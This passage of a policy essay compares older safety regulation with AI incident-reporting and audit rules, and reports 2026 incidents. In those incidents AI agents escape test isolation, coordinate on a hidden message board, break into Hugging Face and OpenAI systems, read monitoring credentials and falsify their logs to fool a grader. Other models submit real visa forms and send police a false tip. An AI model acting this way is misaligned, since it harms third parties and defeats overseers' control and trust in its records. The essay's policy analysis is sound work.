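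NASA has received more than 2 million reports, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The best-known result is the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from chatting or doing other non-essential tasks during critical parts of a flight. Linda Connell, then the programme's director, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the rule came from these reports.

The system's record looks less impressive when measured by its alerts, the warnings it sends to people who might fix a problem. It issued 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and received 939 responses. In 32% of the responses, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert, or about 14 for every 100 alerts issued. In another 22%, the recipient disputed the facts. The true rate of action could be higher, because some recipients may have acted without replying.

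Having information about a danger also did not prevent the worst American air accident since 2001. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Flying* magazine reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft there from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the NTSB, the board that investigates American air accidents, found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time.

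In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress that controllers had grown used to a "make it work" approach under heavy traffic. They relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners, and each night without a collision made the practice seem safer. A retired FAA specialist working at the tower had told its manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes. AI incident reports could go unused in the same way.

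### Banks: sound one by one

Bank supervision began with a harm that any customer could understand, which was losing their savings when a bank failed. The United States created a federal supervisor for national banks in 1863 and added deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had collapsed. Examiners checked each bank's loans and whether it had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

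This approach missed dangers that came from how institutions affected one another. Before 2008, many firms held investments backed by similar mortgages and paid for them with short-term loans that lenders could stop renewing. When one firm sold these investments to protect itself, it pushed down their price and could weaken the other firms that held them. Some of the largest risks were also outside ordinary banks, at the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. Supervisors did use stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad scenario, but Carpenter and Ezell note that these tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

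Yet the old system helped once the crisis came. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies tested the 19 largest American bank groups against the same scenarios, and by May they had told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. They could do this in about three months because they already had examiners, data and legal authority over those banks. The following year Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the main regulators together to look for threats to the whole financial system. Britain and the European Union set up similar bodies.

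The financial crisis also gives a reason to take everyday harms more seriously. A 1994 law allowed the Federal Reserve to prohibit abusive mortgage lending, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules under that power until July 2008. Earlier rules would have protected borrowers and kept some of the worst loans out of the financial system. Because abusive lending was one of the causes of the crisis, reducing it would have made the crisis less severe even if officials had learned nothing from doing so.

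### Chemicals: forty years with the wrong law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 followed years of alarm about industrial chemicals such as PCBs, which built up in fish and people. The law required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. It allowed about 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without a safety review.

The EPA could in theory act against those older chemicals. But before ordering a company to test one, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment, which was hard to do without test results. To restrict a chemical, it had to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection.

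After about ten years of work, the EPA used its power under the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban most asbestos products in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't properly considered milder measures. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that power before Congress reformed the law in 2016.

This is the clearest case of lock-in among the four industries. Experts knew about the problem for decades, but the EPA couldn't change the statute, and makers of older chemicals had little reason to want it changed. The law even favoured old substances over possibly safer new ones, which the agency did review. Pressure for reform grew as states passed their own restrictions and the European Union made companies supply safety data on existing chemicals, until the industry wanted one national standard too. The 2016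 law requires the EPA to review older chemicals, makes it easier to order tests and drops the "least burdensome" condition. In 2024 the agency banned the only form of asbestos still entering the country, 35 years after its first attempt.

Congress had faced the same problem with drugs. In 1962 it ordered the FDA to review drugs already on sale, and the agency removed many that didn't work. Congress gave the EPA no such instruction for chemicals in 1976. Early European and American AI laws raise a similar question about what they leave out.

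### What the helpful cases had in common

| Case | What officials already had | Did they see the larger danger? | Could they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir, 1937 | Label inspectors | After people had died | Yes, on a technicality |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Safety review before sale | Before approval | Yes |
| Washington collision, 2025 | Years of close-encounter data | The warnings were there | Yes, but they didn't in time |
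| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | Examiners for each bank | Too late | Partly, and better once it had begun |
| Existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | Notice of new chemicals | Often without adequate tests | Rarely |

Thalidomide reached the FDA as a new drug application, like any other. Kelsey, who reviewed it, needed the time, training and authority to refuse weak evidence, but she didn't need to know in advance that the drug caused birth defects. In finance, by contrast, the risk that brought down the system never appeared in any single bank's file, so examining each file more carefully would have helped only a little. For AI, this suggests asking whether a dangerous model would come before the officials who enforce present-harm laws. A regulator of hiring software would see a frontier model only if someone used it for hiring.

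Broad legal powers mattered too. The 1906 act was weak, but it applied to drugs in general, including those invented after it passed. The chemicals law set out in much more detail what the EPA had to prove, and those requirements remained after the reasons for them had gone.

All four industries are also limited as evidence about AI because their early rules mostly covered a product or a company, while many laws on AI's present harms cover how the technology is used. The drug history therefore supports early authority over the makers of a technology more than it supports rules for the employers and lenders who use it.

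### How far can the comparison go?

Four industries are a small sample, and people choose them because they already know the outcomes. The FDA has been the subject of an 800-page history partly because it became powerful, and historians write less about agencies that learned nothing from small harms and then closed. A fairer test would also include industries where governments dealt with catastrophic risk from the start. American officials already had the danger of a major accident in mind when they began licensing civilian nuclear reactors in the 1950s, which shows that an agency doesn't always need decades of practice on smaller harms first.

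The other difficulty is that new regulatory laws tend to follow crises, tragedies or scandals, a pattern that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls a commonplace among scholars. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the aviation reporting system and the financial reforms of 2010 all fit. Chemical regulation partly fits, because reform took longest where the harm was slow and spread out. The 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, led Congress to pass a law on emergency planning and disclosure in 1986, but even then Congress left the 1976 act unchanged.

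If Carpenter is right, a government's preparation determines how it can use the opportunity a disaster creates, and agencies that regulate present harms could supply some of that preparation. But improving regulation this way requires a disaster small enough to recover from, like the one that killed about 100 people before the 1938 law. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks could leave conditions that are hard to escape, in which case the usual cycle of harm and reform would end with the first disaster.

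Governments also had more time to regulate the older technologies. The second drug law came 32 years after the first, and the third came 24 years after that, while sulfanilamide remained the same molecule throughout. But SB 1047's cost threshold would apparently have been out of date within months. Location also matters, since the FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies whatever Germany did. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people apply AI within their own borders, but that traditional methods work less well on the worldwide development of more capable systems.

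Regulators may also learn faster now. Japan, the United States and Canada soon followed Britain in setting up AI safety institutes, and drug regulators have copied one another for decades. European countries long had looser drug approval than the United States, but they tightened their rules, and many observers now consider Europe's rules the stricter of the two. Critics of regulation might have expected competition to weaken American standards instead.

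## Do incident-reporting rules catch the warning signs of a catastrophe?

American aviation officials began collecting reports of near misses only after an airliner flew into a mountain. In AI, a serious and well-documented warning came in July 2026, from an incident that killed nobody. China and the European Union already required incident reports for general-purpose AI a year earlier, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and California passed its own rule in September 2025. But California officials decided that the incident fell below the state's threshold, and lawyers still disagree about whether European law required a report.

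### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, so it gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how they got round both restrictions. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model the company never meant to release.

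The first warning signs appeared in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and on 26 May an agent used the same store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours in late May. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. Security staff rebuilt it and happened to delete the agents' messages in the process, but the leaders of that response didn't know the agents had been using the store as a message board, and the tests resumed.

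By 8 July the agents had a new board. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat, including on other companies' systems. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the open internet, and over the next few days the agents broke into the company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

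Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The first public warning therefore came from the victim, and neither California's rule nor the European one places a duty on victims.

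### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outsiders spend a total of six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined it. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but expected it to help the group.

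They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the automatic marker worked. They already knew how to produce the code each task asked for, but they believed the marker would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the marker made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the marker, not the staff. But tampering for any reason makes it harder to reconstruct an incident from those records.

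The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Outsiders have examined the attack, but only OpenAI has described the signs it missed in May, which are the most important for a warning system to capture.

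METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

### What California makes companies report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm to have occurred. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work), if it "results in death or bodily injury". The second is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

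The fourth category does not. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. But the deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Legislators removed parts of the bill before it became law, leaving it narrower than the July 2025 draft described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

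| Event | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, injury or damage to money or property | Death or injury only |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test for deception | Reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

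Legislators narrowed *SB 53* to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis. Under the July wording, the state could have made a good case for requiring a report on the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI lost control of its agents and another company was harmed. Under the final wording, only the deception category could plausibly apply. The test measured hacking and wasn't designed to elicit deception, which favours a duty to report. But the agents' falsified records were meant for an automatic marker, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this was cheating and showed no extra risk of catastrophe.

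California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it.

The threshold made little difference to what the public learned this time. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report, and OpenAI published its first account within two days. A reporting rule matters more when a company would rather wait. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside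 laboratory's test, and disclosed it when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. But a company can summarise only the risks it has recognised, and at OpenAI, the people in charge in early July had not understood what the message board meant.

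### What counts as serious in Europe

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), counts an event or malfunction involving an AI system as a serious incident only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or "serious harm to a person's health", a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". The word "indirectly" allows for a longer chain of causes, but one of these results must already have occurred. Only the breach of legal obligations can occur without physical damage or disruption.

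The Act uses this definition in two places. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance on that duty. Article 55 requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

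The first duty applies only to certain uses of AI, and it could not cover the Hugging Face incident because testing hacking skill isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. The second duty applies to models, so it could cover the incident, but it depends on a definition written for AI systems, whose failures usually come to light when they hurt someone. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, part of its introductory text, helps a little because it refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". However, a recital guides courts but imposes no duty by itself, and lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to models that are still being tested.

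Legal writers disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover it. They note that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Even on the Commission's reading, a company that stopped its agents one step before a breach might have nothing to report.

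OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which led to further questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent formal requests for information to both companies in October. Anthropic received one because its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation. The EU has achieved more this way than California did through SB 53, although California has since sued OpenAI under older consumer law.

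Companies still have room to decide what to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

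### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some much smaller incidents. It had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that officials processed none of them and that the department found no compromise of its systems.

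In this incident, a model left its test environment and acted in the real world without being told to, as the Hugging Face agents had. The incident was not a catastrophe and would not meet any of SB 53's harm conditions, but a regulator who saw both reports could ask whether the same kind of control had failed.

In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found out in late September and the police in early October, a delay that police officials criticised. A 15-day reporting deadline would have barely shortened it, because the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and most of the delay came before that. The 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will apply from January 2027 has the same limit, so better monitoring would help more than faster reporting.

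### Crash reports for automated vehicles

An older American scheme shows what harm-based reporting does well. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or the more advanced driver-assistance systems. A 1966 law had already given it general powers to demand information, so it didn't have to wait for Congress. No American agency has an equally broad power over AI developers.

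The order originally gave companies one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. It applied if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. Companies running fully automated vehicles also had to report minor crashes every month. Looser terms took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash and don't have to report minor ones that cause $1,000 or less in property damage. A tow-away alone no longer triggers a report on a driver-assistance system.

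The order's best-known test came in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA, but federal officials also had the full video and could compare it with the reports.

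California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. These are small sums for General Motors, but the case showed that a company can face criminal charges for leaving facts out of an incident report. Officials could prove the omission because they had a written report to compare with the video.

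The order has been much less useful for measuring danger. NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, and Tesla accounted for 273. But Tesla had far more of these systems on the road than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data back automatically. Without the number of miles driven, nobody could tell from the count whose system was safest. Reports can also come late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes several months after they happened.

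Several parts of this scheme would transfer to frontier AI, including standard forms, deadlines and penalties for misleading reports. The trigger for reporting, a crash, is harder to transfer. Automated vehicles have many minor crashes for each fatal one, so a rule based on crashes collects plenty of information before the worst happens. A car that runs a red light and hits nobody produces no report, but missing it usually does little harm because another car may make the same mistake and have a minor crash, which would be reported. An AI catastrophe may not be preceded by many smaller incidents of harm.

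### How little a clean record proves

Suppose developers run 1,000 independent tests of powerful agents and no catastrophe follows. If each test has a chance *p* of causing one, the chance of getting through all 1,000 safely is (1 − *p*)^1000. Statisticians find the largest *p* still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, by setting that expression equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

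The record is therefore consistent with a chance of catastrophe as high as about 0.3% per test. The true figure could be far lower, or zero. But at 0.3%, another 1,000 tests would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that each test's result is independent of the others. That assumption failed when the Hugging Face agents found the message board, because nearly all of those active at the height of the attack did the same thing. If 1,000 tests fall into ten groups, and all the tests in a group succeed or fail together, then even after ten clean results each group could still have up to about a 26% chance of failure. Models also change, so a safe record with last year's agents is weak evidence about agents with new capabilities.

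If a database of catastrophic harms is empty, officials who see only that database can't tell whether the risk is tiny or developers have been fairly lucky.

### Learning from what nearly happened

People who doubt the value of incident reporting for catastrophic risk argue that the first catastrophe may leave nobody able to use its lessons. One investigator of the Hugging Face incident, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

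Recording near misses can help solve this problem, because most accidents happen only when several safeguards fail. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of the others, all three will fail together and cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 tests on average. There is a 37% chance that no catastrophe occurs in 1,000 tests, in which case a system that records only catastrophes would contain no reports. A system that records near misses would receive, on average, about 100 reports of the first safeguard failing, including about ten in which the second also failed, so officials would know that both were weak. American nuclear regulators have studied such precursors to severe accidents since 1979.

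Near-miss reports are useful mainly because engineers can use them to identify which safeguard everything now depends on and test it separately. The reports don't prove that this safeguard is strong. If the third safeguard held in all ten cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and the overall limit would be about 0.26%, hardly better than before. If it held in 300 deliberate trials, the limit on its failure rate would fall to about 1% and the overall limit to about one in 10,000, assuming the other two failure rates are known.

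This arithmetic is wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from each other and from the internet, but the agents got around both of these seemingly separate protections through the same software store. A near-miss report can reveal a shared weakness if it describes the cause in some detail, but a count of incidents would not show it.

A near-miss rule might have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days, a report on what its staff saw in late May would have reached officials by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials would have had to notice something in it that OpenAI's managers had missed, and they might have failed, as the FAA did with its data on close encounters over Washington. But writing the report would have made someone at OpenAI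 explain the message board to people outside the team that found it, and that alone might have changed the response on 5 July.

Near misses are also easier to detect for some dangers than for others. A developer can observe its own agents trying to escape a test, but it is much less likely to learn that someone tried and failed to make a pathogen using a model on their own computer.

### Proposals to repair the rules

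GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. The comparison below is based on the text of SB 53, GovAI's account of the European rules and Hoefer's account of the American federal guidance.

| GovAI's recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Only the voluntary federal guidance covers them |
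| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | SB 53 includes internal use, but usually only if someone dies or suffers injury |
| Investigate sufficiently serious cases independently | Neither SB 53 nor the EU regime requires this |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | SB 53 has no such duty |
| Specify what data developers must keep | The voluntary federal guidance asks for preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs |
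| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but gives no immunity |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share lessons | The EU requires information on corrective measures; California will publish only anonymised summaries, from 2027 |

Safe harbours, which are promises not to penalise companies for what they report, are probably the most difficult proposal. American pilots report their mistakes partly because the FAA waives small penalties for those who do. A frontier developer has much more at stake. As Hoefer points out, a frank account of which safeguards failed and when engineers knew would help the next developer, but also a prosecutor or someone suing the company. According to act legal, the European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is useful reassurance, but a regulator can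 still investigate what the report describes.

An overly generous safe harbour could also let a company escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it promptly. The aviation scheme avoids this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations. An AI version could protect reports of near misses while leaving companies liable for harm to others. OpenAI would then have been protected for a report in May but still liable for the damage in July, which seems the right incentive.

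In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require stronger security throughout development and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins. Monitoring would address the problem in the Philadelphia case, where the developer didn't know there was anything to report.

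The monitoring would also be expensive. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safeguards have added great cost and delays to its research. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies may be able to absorb such costs while their competitors can't. That possible advantage is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. SB 53's heavier duties already apply only to the largest developers, and legislators could limit the monitoring duty in the same way.

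In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

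Their definitions fit the events of 2026 much better than SB 53's do. In Hoefer's summary, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications look like control incidents. The category excludes agents that misbehave mainly because an attacker has tricked them, which keeps ordinary hacking separate from failures of the model.

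Much will depend on how the rules define "significant." OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run. A definition that covered every probe would produce far more reports than officials could read, while a narrow one would let companies leave incidents like the message board unreported. A reasonable compromise would be to require brief, standard reports on most events and full investigations of a few.

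### What has become law

Very little of this was binding by the end of November 2026. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. SB 53's definition remained narrow, and the laws in New York and Illinois use essentially the same one. Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had committed to controls and audits in a White House accord, but the accord is not a statute.

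California could partly address near misses without a new bill. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. If the October guidance qualifies, its voluntary rule on near misses could become enforceable against any company that opts in. But the state could not make companies opt in, and those that most need a near-miss rule might be the least likely to do so.

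Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that even a better rule for frontier developers would miss too much. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from one device to the next. When people run such models themselves, the original developer may never see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from across the supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents. They would base the duty to report on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than on training compute.

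Their proposal is the closest of these to the stepping-stone claim, because it would bring everyday failures and frontier incidents into the same system. A hospital that reported a faulty agent might reveal a weakness that also exists in a laboratory's most advanced model. But the system would also receive many more reports, from organisations with less technical knowledge than OpenAI, and there is no agreed standard yet for what those reports should contain.

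## Can audits designed for bias and online platforms be extended to frontier models?

Third-party audits could catch some of the problems that companies miss and so never report. Two audit laws aimed at present harms have been in force long enough to judge. New York City has enforced its requirement for yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the first audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act came out in late 2024. Researchers who read the results found serious problems with both.

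### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

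The auditor's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software advances 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.67 figure, keep using the software and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws would apply.

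*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since coverage depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the software's score. Some may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have posted their reports somewhere hard to find. The researchers list seven such explanations and use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

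Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. A rejected applicant could use a low ratio in a discrimination case, and the case might cost the employer far more than the city's maximum penalty of $1,500 a day. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may help explain why only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

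*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, which counted ratios rather than audits. The reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, so each report had many chances to include a low one.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the rate for women would be 45 out of 150, and their ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, it would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how much data was missing and found that 70%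 of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator.

The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the law's first two years by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

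The department did not use its own workbook for checking compliance or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. After two years of enforcing an audit law, its staff had evidently not learned to recognise a bad audit, which is discouraging for the claim that rules for today's AI harms prepare governments for catastrophic risk.

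Better enforcement would not have solved every problem, because the law puts its duties on employers, and most employers lease their software from vendors. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor can typically see the vendor's model or training data. With so little access, an auditor of a frontier model could learn only how one customer's product behaves.

### Europe's platform audits

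The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Each must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and threats to public health, elections and children. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and must publish the report. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, points out that the platforms choose and pay these auditors, and that large accounting firms often lack expertise in human rights. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

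The auditors have much better access than their counterparts in New York because platforms must give them all relevant data, including data about algorithms. But Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found little sign of ambitious testing in the first reports. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied its criteria from the wording of the law and added Meta's definitions of vague terms where Meta had supplied them. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, so Meta in effect wrote part of the standard for its own audit.

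EY's audit of YouTube included some inspection of the code and documents behind its recommendations. But EY declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, partly because algorithms may not always work as intended. Holznagel argues that this possibility is a reason to test them.

Part of the trouble is that audits of online platforms use methods from accounting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which followed an international assurance standard called ISAE 3000. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. These methods suit a company's system for approving invoices, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today. They are less suited to a recommendation algorithm, which responds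 to its users and can change from week to week.

Solarova and colleagues give an example of what document checks can miss. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, and one reason it gives is that they commented on similar videos. Earlier researchers found this explanation on 34% of the videos TikTok showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run simulated accounts like these and record what the algorithm does. Small choices about an account or the length of a session can change the result of such tests.

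In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met their main risk duties, because the European Commission was already investigating those companies. The auditors said the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its opinion anyway, and some of its findings were negative. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and replaced it with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some European audit rules require it periodically. But if a platform can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, other auditors will see that criticism could lose them a client.

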